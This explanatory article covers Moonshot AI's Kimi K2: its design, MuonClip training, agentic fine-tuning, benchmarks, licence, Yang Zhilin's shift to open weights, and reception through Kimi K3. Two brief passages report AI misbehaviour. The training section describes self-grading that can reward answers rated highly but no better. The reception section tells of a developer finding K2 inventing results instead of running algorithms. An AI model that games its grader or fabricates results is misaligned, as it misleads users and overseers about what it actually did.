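# Yang Zhilin and the open-weight release of Kimi K2

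## What is Kimi K2, and how was it built?

Kimi K2 is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 11 July 2025. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training, and use them to run or modify the model on their own computers. K2 has about a trillion weights. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Claude, are available only through their developers' apps or paid interfaces. Moonshot built K2 for agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps and bases each step on the results so far.

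Yang Zhilin, who leads Moonshot, studied at Tsinghua University and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026) lists Transformer-XL and XLNet, both from 2019, as his best-known papers. Transformer-XL let a language model carry over information from earlier parts of a long text, which older designs lost at the end of each fixed window. XLNet trained a model to predict words in many different orders instead of only from left to right. Yang co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. The company promoted its first product, the chatbot Kimi, for the length of the texts it could read, and kept its main models closed until K2.

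### The release and its licence

Moonshot released two versions. Kimi-K2-Base is the model after its initial training on a huge body of text, for researchers who want to train it further. Kimi-K2-Instruct has had additional training in conversation and tool use. According to Moonshot AI's release page, *Kimi K2*, anyone could use the model for free on kimi.com from the first day, and developers could pay to connect their own software to it. The model could not yet process images.

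Moonshot called this "open-sourcing". Strictly, open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, as the standard MIT licence does. K2 was released under Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which adds one condition. Commercial products or services with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2" on their user interface. The condition also covers products that run on a modified K2, so further training does not remove it. Moonshot charges no fee above the thresholds, and for nearly everyone else the licence works like ordinary MIT. The programmer Simon Willison still called the licence "janky" in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

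Moonshot stores K2's weights at roughly one byte each, which makes the download about a terabyte, far more than a single graphics processor can hold. In practice, although users are permitted to run the model themselves, most use it on somebody else's servers.

### A sparser relative of DeepSeek-V3

K2's design closely follows DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024. Both are mixture-of-experts models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks, called experts, that a layer contains. The parameters that the model uses for any one token are its active parameters, and they largely determine how much computation a token costs. The technical report by Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), *Kimi K2*, sets the two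 designs side by side:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

In both models, every token also passes through one shared expert. K2 is about 50 per cent larger than DeepSeek-V3 but uses slightly less computation per token, activating about 3 per cent of its parameters for each one.

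Moonshot added the extra experts after a series of experiments on smaller models. It held the active parameters fixed and changed only the sparsity, the total number of experts divided by the number in use. For the same amount of computation, more experts gave a lower loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. To reach a given loss, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less computation than one with a sparsity of 8, but only 1.15 times less than one with a sparsity of 32, which is DeepSeek-V3's level. Moonshot settled on 48 because the returns were shrinking and each added expert takes up memory and complicates communication between machines. It has since gone slightly higher with Kimi K3, of July 2026, which uses 16 of 896 experts, a sparsity of 56, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

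Bai and colleagues cut the number of attention heads to reduce the computation needed for long texts. An attention head works out how much each earlier token matters to the current one, so the computation it needs grows with the length of the text, and an agent that keeps reading files and tool results soon has a very long text to process. They calculated that at 128,000 tokens, using 128 heads instead of 64 would have raised the computation needed to run K2 by 83 per cent. In their experiments, doubling the heads improved the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, which they decided did not justify the extra computation. K2's scores on long texts show no sign of a heavy penalty. It beat DeepSeek's model on one retrieval test (55.0 against 50.8) and trailed it by about two points on two tests of reasoning over long documents, although the models differ in too many other ways for these results to isolate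 the effect of the heads.

### MuonClip

Moonshot argued on its release page that the amount a model learns from each token had become critical because good text is in limited supply. It had models rewrite part of the training text to present the same material in different words. It also chose an unusual optimizer, Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's prediction errors into changes to its weights. Most developers use AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of weights at once. An update to that matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with its own strength (these strengths are called singular values). Muon makes all the strengths equal before applying the update, so that a rare pattern in the data gets as large a step as a common one.

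Moonshot had already shown with Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, that a model learns more per token when trained with Muon than with AdamW. But the Moonshot researcher Jianlin Su (2025) recounts in *QK-Clip* that attention scores grew uncontrollably when Moonshot used Muon to train models with more than 100 billion parameters.

Inside an attention head, one weight matrix, W_q, turns the current token's representation into a list of numbers called a query, and another, W_k, turns each earlier token's representation into a key. An earlier token's score is the dot product of the query and that token's key, q · k, and the head converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. If one score is much higher than the rest, its token gets almost all the attention. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) links this concentration of attention to unstable training. In a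 medium-sized trial with plain Muon, Moonshot saw the largest scores pass 1,000.

Bai and colleagues hypothesize that the growth comes from the way Muon updates W_q and W_k. A score can be no larger than the product of the sizes of the two token representations and the two matrices. The model keeps the representations within bounds at every layer, so runaway scores have to come from the matrices. An AdamW update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, whereas a Muon update pushes equally in all of them. That makes it more likely that some direction in the update lines up with one already present in the matrix, and when it does, their strengths add. Because the score multiplies the two matrices together, it quadruples if both double. Their evidence is that Moonlight's weights were more evenly spread across directions under Muon than under Adam, the method AdamW is based on.

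Their remedy, QK-Clip, leaves Muon alone and corrects the weights afterwards. Muon and QK-Clip together make MuonClip. One training step goes like this:

1. While the model processes a batch of text, the software records the largest score in each head, S.
2. Muon updates the weights as usual.
3. For each head, the software compares S with a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100. If S is no larger, nothing happens.
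4. If S is larger, the software computes the factor γ = τ / S and multiplies both W_q and W_k by the square root of γ.

If an ordinary attention head's largest score is 400, the factor is 100 / 400 = 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. Multiplying W_q and W_k by 0.5 halves every query and key, so each score falls to a quarter of its former value. A score of 400 becomes 100, and a score of 200 becomes 50. The tokens keep their ranking, but the gaps between their scores narrow. The correction comes after the batch, so it takes effect from the next one.

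K2 uses a variation of this method because its attention heads follow DeepSeek's memory-saving design, multi-head latent attention. All the heads in a layer share the part of the key that encodes position, so shrinking that part to correct one head would also affect the others. QK-Clip therefore leaves the shared part unchanged and applies the full factor, 0.25 in the example, to the matching part of that head's query.

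With MuonClip, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that can force engineers to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. In the first 70,000 steps, about 30 per cent of the run, 12.7 per cent of the heads exceeded the threshold at least once. After that, all heads stayed below it and the clip no longer activated. To check for side effects, Moonshot also trained two small models, one with a much stricter threshold of 30, and found no meaningful difference in loss.

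A smooth run at this scale is good evidence that the method works, though Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model without the clip for comparison. Others have since adopted the method. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another large mixture-of-experts model, describes the same growth in scores under Muon and the same fix, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists MuonClip among the features of a widely used training library. However, the fix is narrow. In tests on a small model at a high learning rate, *Musec* (2026) found that MuonClip slowed the growth of the query and key matrices but left the model's other matrices enlarged.

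Whether Moonshot needed a new method is also disputed. The usual remedy is to normalise queries and keys, bringing each to a standard size before multiplying them. Moonshot rejected this because multi-head latent attention never stores the full keys that normalisation seems to require. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *QK-Normed MLA* that storing one extra number per token for each group of heads is enough, and that this reduces speed by less than 2 per cent. They then trained models of 400 million parameters with each method. The normalised version had the lower loss throughout and averaged 46.33 on a set of standard tests, against 44.75 with QK-Clip. When they deliberately raised the learning rate to an extreme level, the QK-Clip run broke down at step 884, while the normalised run continued. K2 is about 2,600 times larger than these models, and Han and colleagues make no claim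 about behaviour at that scale. Moonshot's stated reason for rejecting normalisation was therefore mistaken, but nobody has shown that K2 would have been better with it.

### Training for agentic tasks

All this produces Kimi-K2-Base, which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to carry out tasks. To make Instruct, Moonshot first trained the model on examples of good responses. Its earlier model K1.5 and several specialised in-house models generated many of these examples, and human or automated judges removed the poor ones. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and according to Bai and colleagues, Moonshot used its own models for this.

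Examples of tool use are harder to find, because few people record every step of a job and every response from the software. Moonshot therefore made its own. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub, all built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It had language models invent over 20,000 more, in fields from financial trading to robot control. It then created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and a selection of these tools, and wrote tasks for them with a rubric defining success.

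The agents then worked in a simulation. A language model played the user, with a persona and a manner of speaking. Another program simulated the tools, tracking what each action changed and occasionally returning a partial failure or an odd result, as real software does. A third model judged each attempt against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successes, tens of thousands of them, as training examples. Simulated tools can misrepresent real ones, so for programming, where such errors matter most, Moonshot ran the code in real environments and judged it by the software's own tests.

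The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems itself and learns from rewards. K2 answered each problem several times. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowered that of the rest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the previous version of the model. Where possible, rewards were based on answers a computer could check, such as solutions to maths problems, logic puzzles or programming tasks with tests. Moonshot chose moderately difficult problems, since a model learns little from those it always or never solves. It also penalised answers that exceeded a length limit.

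For tasks whose results a program can't check, such as writing a good essay, K2 graded itself by comparing pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. A model trained this way may learn to produce answers that it rates highly but that are no better. To guard against this, Moonshot kept retraining the grader on tasks a program could check, hoping that its improved judgement would carry over to subjective ones. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics, which reward direct answers and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", may make K2 sound too certain on open questions.

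### Scores in July 2025

K2 is a non-thinking model, which means it answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. Moonshot compared it only with other models in non-thinking mode and ran most of the tests itself. The main exceptions are the results marked with an asterisk, which Moonshot took from the other developers' publications.

| Test | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
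|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | 65.8 | 38.8 | 72.5* | 54.6 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 70.6 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 74.8 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 56.5 | 39.0 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 65.8 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 38.6 |
| ACEBench | 76.5 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 53.7 | 46.9 | 47.4 | 44.7 |
| SimpleQA | 31.0 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 42.3 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in open-source Python programs, which the model has to repair so that the program's tests pass. K2 scored well ahead of GPT-4.1 and the other open-weight models, and about seven points behind Claude Opus 4. Its score rose to 71.6 when it could make several attempts and a Moonshot scoring model chose among them. Anthropic produced the Claude figures using its own set-up, so a gap of a point or two would mean little, but a seven-point gap is harder to attribute to differences in set-up.

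The tests of tool use bear most directly on what Moonshot set out to build. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service in which both the agent and the customer can act, for instance to get a phone working again, and ACEBench checks whether a model calls the right tools correctly. Bai and colleagues write that K2 was "substantially outperforming all baselines" on both, but their own figures contradict this. K2 scored 66.1 overall on Tau2-Bench, below Claude Opus 4's 67.6, and 76.5 on ACEBench, where GPT-4.1 led with 80.1. The claim holds on Tau2-Bench if "all baselines" means only the open-weight ones, the better of which scored 48.8. They make a similar mistake on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where they write that K2 leads every non-thinking rival by at least five points, though their table shows Opus 4 just 0.2 behind.

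K2 beat the closed models most clearly in competition programming, measured by LiveCodeBench, and in mathematics. It was worse than GPT-4.1 at recalling facts, which SimpleQA measures. Bai and colleagues conclude that K2 was "the most capable open-weight LLM to date", but their comparison cannot establish this because it excludes thinking models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose weights had been public since January 2025. In the abstract, they claim only that K2 had the best results among open non-thinking models, and the table supports this on most tests.

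Moonshot listed several of K2's faults at its release. On hard reasoning problems, or when a tool's description was unclear, K2 could write far too much, which sometimes cut off its answer or left a tool call incomplete. It did worse on some tasks when tools it didn't need were switched on. It also tended to produce worse software when asked for a complete project in a single prompt than when it worked step by step in an agentic coding program.

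## Why did Yang Zhilin open the weights after a closed start?

### The closed period

Moonshot launched the Kimi chatbot in October 2023. Kimi could read 200,000 Chinese characters at once, and Yang made this capacity, known as context length, central to the company's strategy. He explained why in a February 2024 interview with the Chinese technology publication Overseas Unicorn, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He argued that language models would become a new kind of computer, with the context as their memory. With enough context, a chatbot could use a user's whole history to adapt its answers to that person. Yang considered this personalisation the ultimate value of an AI product. He also expected it to replace fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further for a particular customer or job. Fine-tuning is one of the main reasons developers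 want a model's weights, so if Yang was right, open weights would be much less useful.

The company aimed Kimi at consumers from the beginning, although selling to businesses offered a more certain income. Yang expected user data to eventually matter more than better base models and become the lasting advantage in AI. For the time being, he said, base models mattered far more, because each new generation made the data gathered with the previous one almost worthless. He saw early signs of the change in image generation. Midjourney, a closed service, was improving with the help of its users. Stable Diffusion, an open model, was in "an awkward position" because its users were so dispersed that it could improve only through a better base model.

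Later that month, the journalist Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News asked Yang about open models. In the interview, published on 29 February 2024, Yang said that they were behind closed models and did not seem to be catching up. He argued that anyone could contribute to a traditional open-source project, but open models were developed centrally, and many outside contributions had never been tested with enough computing power. He thought talent and capital would gather around closed models. For a company with a leading model, he said, "open-sourcing it is most likely unreasonable". He expected open releases from companies that had fallen behind, whose models were worth little anyway, or from companies releasing small models to disrupt the market.

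This was a commercial judgement, but Yang may have been more sympathetic to openness in principle. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, a profile written soon after K2's release, draws on a podcast he recorded more than a year earlier. It paraphrases him as believing that open source would help decentralise AI and keep it out of the control of a few. The profile does not quote him directly or make clear when he said this, so it is weak evidence that he wanted to open Moonshot's own models in 2024.

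### From K1.5 to K2

The consumer strategy soon struggled. Kimi fell from third in China by monthly users in August 2024 to seventh by June 2025. According to AI Proem, Yang scaled back some of the company's consumer ambitions in late 2024 and moved resources back to developing models. If user data was to be the lasting advantage, larger rivals were now better placed to collect it.

In January 2025 Moonshot announced K1.5, a model trained to reason at length, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot kept K1.5's weights private, while DeepSeek published R1's and became famous around the world. The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) links Moonshot's shift to open weights to DeepSeek's sudden prominence. The timing fits, since over the following months Moonshot published the weights of Moonlight, its test model for the Muon optimizer, then Kimi-VL, which can process images,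 and Kimi-Dev, a programming model. K2 followed in July.

R1 had also weakened one of Yang's premises, since an open model was now competing with the best closed ones. But Moonshot still acted within the exceptions he had allowed in February 2024. It opened small models first. By the time it opened its main model, it had lost ground in the chatbot market, and K2 still trailed Claude Opus 4 at repairing software. The release therefore doesn't show that Yang had given up his view that a company in the lead should keep its model closed.

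### An engineer's account

The most detailed explanation from inside the company at the time came from a Moonshot engineer, who wrote a blog post in Chinese shortly after K2's release. Kellogg quotes a machine translation of it in *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*. The engineer's first reason was reputation, since a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention and might have been criticised even if it performed well. K1.5 supports the point, because it remained much less well known than R1. K2's licence also supports it, because it gives Moonshot publicity from very large businesses but no fee.

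A second reason was help from other developers. Within 24 hours of the release, outsiders had adapted K2 to MLX, Apple's software for running models on its computers, and produced a 4-bit version, which roughly halves the download size. The engineer wrote that Moonshot did not have the staff to do this work itself. Yang's 2024 doubts hardly apply to such contributions, because developers can test them without a huge training run. But these contributions make a model easier to run and do little to make it more capable, and Yang had been talking about progress in capability.

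The engineer's main reason for publishing the weights was that it would impose higher technical standards. Users of a closed chatbot can't tell what produces its answers. The engineer cited rumours that some large companies had dozens of models behind a single chatbot, with hundreds of categories of request and a separate workflow for many of them. The engineer thought this could be an easy way to improve a product but would do little to advance general AI, and that a start-up competing this way would lose to companies with product managers "polishing every button". A model that anyone can download has to work well without hidden models and workflows, so publishing the weights would force Moonshot to build a better one.

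K2's main test scores support this, since outsiders could run the published model and check them. One exception is the higher of its two scores on SWE-bench Verified, which depended on a separate scoring model. The discipline also applies only to the finished model. Moonshot did not publish K2's training data, so outsiders cannot repeat its training.

### Commercial explanations

Outside observers have mostly looked for a business motive. Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* placed the launch within a wider move towards open models to gain users and improve efficiency, and described Moonshot as trying to keep an edge over rivals such as DeepSeek. Free weights let developers try a model without committing to its maker, and some may later pay for the maker's own service. Moonshot sold access to K2 from the first day, which fits this explanation.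 But the weights also let competitors sell access to K2 without owing Moonshot anything under the K2 licence.

AI Proem saw this as the main weakness in the business. OpenAI controls both its model and the app most people use to reach it, so it can raise prices, sell extra services and keep the data. A company whose model runs inside other companies' products has less control over all three. The profile suggested that Moonshot could instead become a key supplier to Chinese technology companies, but warned that those companies could replace its model with a cheaper open one or one of their own.

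Open models also let companies learn from one another. AI Proem cites the investor Bill Gurley, who argued that Chinese developers could improve faster because each could build on the others' published work. In AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, Tiezhen Wang, formerly of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes open source as a way of coordinating research as well as distributing it. K2 is a good example, since it drew on DeepSeek-V3 and others later adopted MuonClip. This explains why Chinese companies as a group gain from openness better than it explains Moonshot's decision, because Moonshot could have used DeepSeek's design and kept the result closed.

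Kyle Chan, who has studied China's technology sectors at Princeton University, points to a shortage of computing power. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can serve only as many customers as those servers can handle. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on machines they have already bought. "It's like an amplifying effect," Chan said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, which appeared after Kimi K3 was announced in July 2026 but before its weights were published.

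Chan was talking about K3, and the explanation is less certain for K2. In February 2024, Yang told Tencent News that he did not expect graphics processors, the chips that run these models, to be a major bottleneck for the next one or two years. By March 2026, he described large-scale computing infrastructure as the likely bottleneck. A shortage of computing power may therefore have become a stronger reason for staying open than it was for opening K2.

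Official encouragement may have played a similar part. AI Proem describes the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai as the first time China's government had publicly embraced open source at a national level, and concludes that openness had become partly a "top-down driven movement". The conference took place in late July 2025, two weeks after K2's release, so it cannot have prompted the decision to open the weights. But it could have made a later return to closed models more awkward.

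### Yang's case for openness

Yang made his fullest case for open models in a speech on 25 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026) reports him as saying that open models such as Kimi K2.5, a successor to K2, were becoming a new standard. His evidence was that hardware makers often had to run open models on their products to show that the products had improved.

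This would be hard to do with a closed model, because a chip maker needs the weights to run a model on a new chip and adjust its software to suit. The developer also benefits if chip makers work to make its models run fast. Yang has shown an interest in this elsewhere. In *Positioning Chinese large models as a foundation for global innovation*, an article based on an interview with the state newspaper People's Daily, Yang writes that a recent Moonshot design lets a wider range of Chinese chips run large models effectively and lowers the cost.

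He made an economic argument for open models in an interview with China Daily during the forum, republished by BCCCI as *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. As the leading models become equally capable, he said, companies will compete less on algorithms and more on how quickly they can build "token factories", the computing centres where models produce their output. He said closed models will keep part of the market, but open models can draw in more developers, applications and sales channels, so together they may produce more tokens and more economic value.

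Yang made his argument conditional on open models catching up, which is the main difference from his position in 2024. He told Overseas Unicorn that year that the best model would enjoy a "superstar premium" over the next five years, drawing far more users than the runner-up, and that AI would become as interchangeable as electricity only after about fifty years. A company that expects such a premium has good reason to keep its model closed. That reason largely disappears if several models are about equally good, because customers can switch to a rival and secrecy offers less protection.

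Even if open models produce most of the world's tokens, Moonshot will not necessarily be paid for them. When another company runs K2 and charges for it, the tokens count toward the total Yang described, but that company gets the money. In the People's Daily article, Yang reported strong growth in paid use of Moonshot's own service, particularly among overseas developers, but gave no figures. This shows that a company can sell access to a model whose weights are free, but not whether Moonshot would have earned more by keeping the weights closed.

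The article also presents openness as a matter of national strength and international cooperation. Yang calls Chinese open models "a distinct path from closed, proprietary systems", suited to worldwide use, and adds that "many hands make light work". Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Large Models Lead Global Innovation* (2026) carried some of the same remarks in May. In 2024, by contrast, he had doubted the value of many outside contributions, and when Tencent News asked whether he wanted to build the Chinese OpenAI, he said Moonshot did not want to be "China's" anything. His views may have changed with experience, but he was now also speaking to the Communist Party's main newspaper about a policy the government supported. His arguments to China Daily about competition are probably a better guide to how he makes decisions.

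### How firm is the commitment?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024, "We won't choose closed-source." China Daily (2025) quotes this next to a milder statement from Moonshot, which expected more AI companies to adopt open source. In 2026, Yang gave reasons why openness could be the better strategy, but these are not a promise like Liang's.

When Yang and some of his colleagues answered questions on Reddit in November 2025, one of Moonshot's founders suggested that the company might close a future model if models became "more and more dangerous". The founder did not say how dangerous a model would have to be or who would decide. The founders were posting under usernames in an informal session, and the remark may have been half a joke, so it is not good evidence of Yang's settled policy. In an interview about K2 quoted in The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, Yang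 said he did not expect AI to destroy civilisation, but added that "you can't say that there is no risk".

Moonshot could publish the weights of some models but keep its most capable ones closed, as OpenAI and Google do. It did not do this with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it announced in mid-July 2026 as its most capable so far. But while K2's weights were available on the day of its release, K3 was at first available only through Moonshot's website and paid interface, and Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July, as Willison (2026) reported.

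The K3 licence is a more lasting change. The K2 licence let companies of any size run the model and sell access to it without asking Moonshot, as long as the largest ones displayed the model's name. Under the K3 licence, large businesses that host the model on their own servers and charge others to use it must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. This takes K3 further from open source in the strict sense, which does not let a developer decide which businesses may use its work. The condition does not affect people who download K3 only for their own use, but few have the hardware to run a model nearly three times the size of K2.

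The condition therefore applies to the companies that, according to Chan, make open weights worthwhile for a developer short of computing power. He expected Databricks, a large American data company, to offer K3. Moonshot still needs such companies to reach more users, but it can now ask for a share of their income from the model or refuse permission. If it asks for too much, they can switch to another open model, such as K2, whose weights people have already downloaded under the earlier licence.

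## How was Kimi K2 received and used outside China?

### The first weeks

Much of the early coverage abroad compared K2 with R1, the model that had made DeepSeek famous six months earlier. The journal *Nature* called K2 "another DeepSeek moment", according to *Chinese AI model Kimi K2 marks 'another DeepSeek moment'* (2025), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua carried in China Daily. *Nature* took the arrival of a second strong model so soon as a sign that China's progress was sustained. The writer Azeem Azhar, cited in Semafor's *Chinese AI startup's low-cost model challenges US competitors* (2025), likened R1 to Sputnik and K2 to Yuri Gagarin's flight four years later, which proved that the first success was no fluke.

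Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who campaigns for open models in the United States, considered K2 the best open model "by a clear margin". But in Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, he expected a slower reaction than DeepSeek's R1 had received. R1 was the first model to show users its chain of reasoning, which attracted people well outside the technical community, and K2 had nothing comparable. The public had also already learned from DeepSeek that a final training run could be cheap.

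On the day of K2's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's own open-weight model, saying it needed more safety tests. Many people assumed K2 was the real reason, but someone at OpenAI told Lambert that this was very likely untrue. By the end of the month, after further releases from the Chinese developers Alibaba and Z.ai, Willison (2025) wondered whether OpenAI was waiting until its model could clearly beat the Chinese ones.

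Developers who tried K2 particularly liked its writing. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions, along with early independent test results, in his newsletter post *Kimi K2*. K2 came first on a creative-writing test and on Lech Mazur's short-story test, ahead of OpenAI's o3. Language models grade such tests, which may have helped K2 because Moonshot had trained it partly on a language model's judgement of its answers. Mazur's summary also criticised the stories for neat endings and for characters who mainly served the theme. Mowshowitz suspected that K2 appealed partly because it differed from the American models, whose habits readers already knew.

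Opinions of K2 on technical work were more divided. A developer named Hrishi had it edit a software project for four hours with little more than an occasional instruction to keep going, and called it the best open agentic model he had tested. Another, Hannes, gave it a geometric packing problem and found that it kept inventing results instead of running the algorithms. K2 also did badly on Mazur's test of hallucination, the tendency to make things up, which fits its modest score for recalling facts in Moonshot's own tests. Most of these reports describe one person's trial of a few tasks, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistake K2 made than of how often it made them. In IBM's panel discussion *Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 vibe check and Google's data center investments*, Abraham Daniels said that K2 looked great but that nobody yet knew whether it was any better.

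### Votes, downloads and traffic

Bai and colleagues report that K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena on 17 July 2025, with over 3,000 votes. Users of the site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranking includes closed models and reflects questions that people actually ask. But users may prefer an answer for its style or miss an error in it, and few of them test a model on long agentic tasks, which Moonshot built K2 to do. With 3,000 votes, chance alone can shift a model's share of wins by nearly two percentage points either way, enough to change its rank among close rivals.

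K2 also rose quickly on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In a snapshot from about 12 July, K2-Instruct had the site's highest trending score but only 13,356 downloads. By 7 August it had passed 400,000 downloads in a month, an average of 16,000 a day, according to KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025). An earlier review on the site, *No BS*, called the reception "somewhat lukewarm" because K2 had fewer than 100,000 downloads in a month when DeepSeek-V3 had more than 400,000. At 16,000 a day, K2 would have passed 100,000 within a week, so the review was probably comparing a few days of K2 downloads with a whole month of DeepSeek-V3 downloads.

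A count of 400,000 downloads could represent more or fewer than 400,000 users. Hugging Face usually counts requests for a small configuration file, and automated systems can make the same request many times. A hosting company, however, may download the weights once and serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face acknowledged in November 2026 that its figures do not measure paid-interface use, private installations or market share, according to a summary by news.baeke.info (2026).

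Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, is closer to a measure of use. Within days of its release, K2 was handling more traffic there than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the same week. But OpenRouter had just begun offering K2 for free, and its customers are a small, unusual part of the market. Its rankings count tokens, so they are a poor guide to how much customers spend.

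### Running a terabyte model

The main practical concern about K2 was its size. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the download at 958.52 gigabytes and thought it might be the largest open-weight model yet. The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* estimated that a business would probably need several Nvidia B200 processors, or more than one server with the older Hopper chips, to run K2.

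The 4-bit version made for Apple computers ran on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Willison later priced such machines at $10,000 each, which a small company could afford but most individuals could not. The software company Unsloth compressed K2 further, to fit on devices with 250 gigabytes of combined memory and disk space, as *Born To Be Agentic* describes. Compression on this scale stores each weight less precisely and can make a model's answers worse.

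Hosted copies let people use K2 without buying the hardware to run it. The American chip company Groq ran K2 at about 200 tokens per second, more than four times the speed reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Groq charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, compared with Moonshot's $0.60 and $2.50. Groq's customers could use K2 without sending their data to Moonshot, and some evidently thought the speed was worth the higher price.

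### Who used K2 itself

Few companies are publicly known to have used the original K2. Three days after the release, the American search company Perplexity planned to train it further for its own purposes, according to KrASIA's *Perplexity AI taps Kimi K2 for model training*. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said K2 had done well in internal tests, but the plan doesn't show that a product followed. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said his team had moved significant workloads to K2, according to Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*.

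Individual developers could easily try K2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because Moonshot had made K2's interface compatible with Claude's. The makers of the most popular coding assistants were slower to adopt it. *No BS* noted that VS Code, Cursor and Replit did not yet offer K2 as a built-in option.

Actual use may have been much higher than companies admitted. In Al Jazeera's *China's AI is quietly making big inroads in Silicon Valley* (2025), Lambert called the public examples the "tip of the iceberg". He said he had heard of prominent American start-ups training on Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek, and that many companies were reluctant to disclose it. His account is second-hand and groups Kimi with three other model families, so it can't show how much of this use involved K2.

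### K2 Thinking and the 4.6 million dollars

Moonshot doubled the length of text K2 could handle to 256,000 tokens in September 2025. On 6 November it released K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several tests. The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025) reported that the release drew new comparisons with R1. Some users complained that K2 Thinking was slow and did not live up to its rankings in everyday use. Yang replied that Moonshot had put performance first and would make later versions more efficient and consistent.

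Press reports also put K2 Thinking's training cost at 4.6 million dollars. When asked about this on Reddit, Yang said that it "is not an official number" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). He did not offer his own figure, and explained that the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments make up a major part of it. Before the final run, a developer pays for trial models, failed ideas and choosing a design, and some of this work also benefits other models.

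The reported 4.6 million dollars is plausible for one final training run of the original K2, but it can't be the cost of developing K2 Thinking, which also needed further training on top of K2. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. By that measure, the original K2's run was about 8 per cent smaller than DeepSeek-V3's, which DeepSeek put at about 5.6 million dollars. At the same price for computing, K2's run would have cost about 5.1 million dollars, somewhat more than the reported number.

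### From K2.5 to K3.1 Pro

Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could process images and video, which K2 could not, and could direct up to 100 copies of itself in parallel. It ranked fifth overall and first among open models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi K2.5 reaches the top of the global open source rankings* (2026).

Kimi K3 drew a much stronger reaction in July. O'Brien (2026) wrote in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that it had surprised the American technology industry. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4 per cent the day after the announcement, although MarketWatch, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, described K3 as adding to a sell-off by investors already worried about spending on AI.

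On K3's first day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early tests and demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability in real work. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that K3 had finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in the Arena's text ranking while costing 40 per cent less. As recently as April, the US government's testing centre had judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American systems. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz objected that Axios had drawn a conclusion about America's lead from a single ranking based on users' votes.

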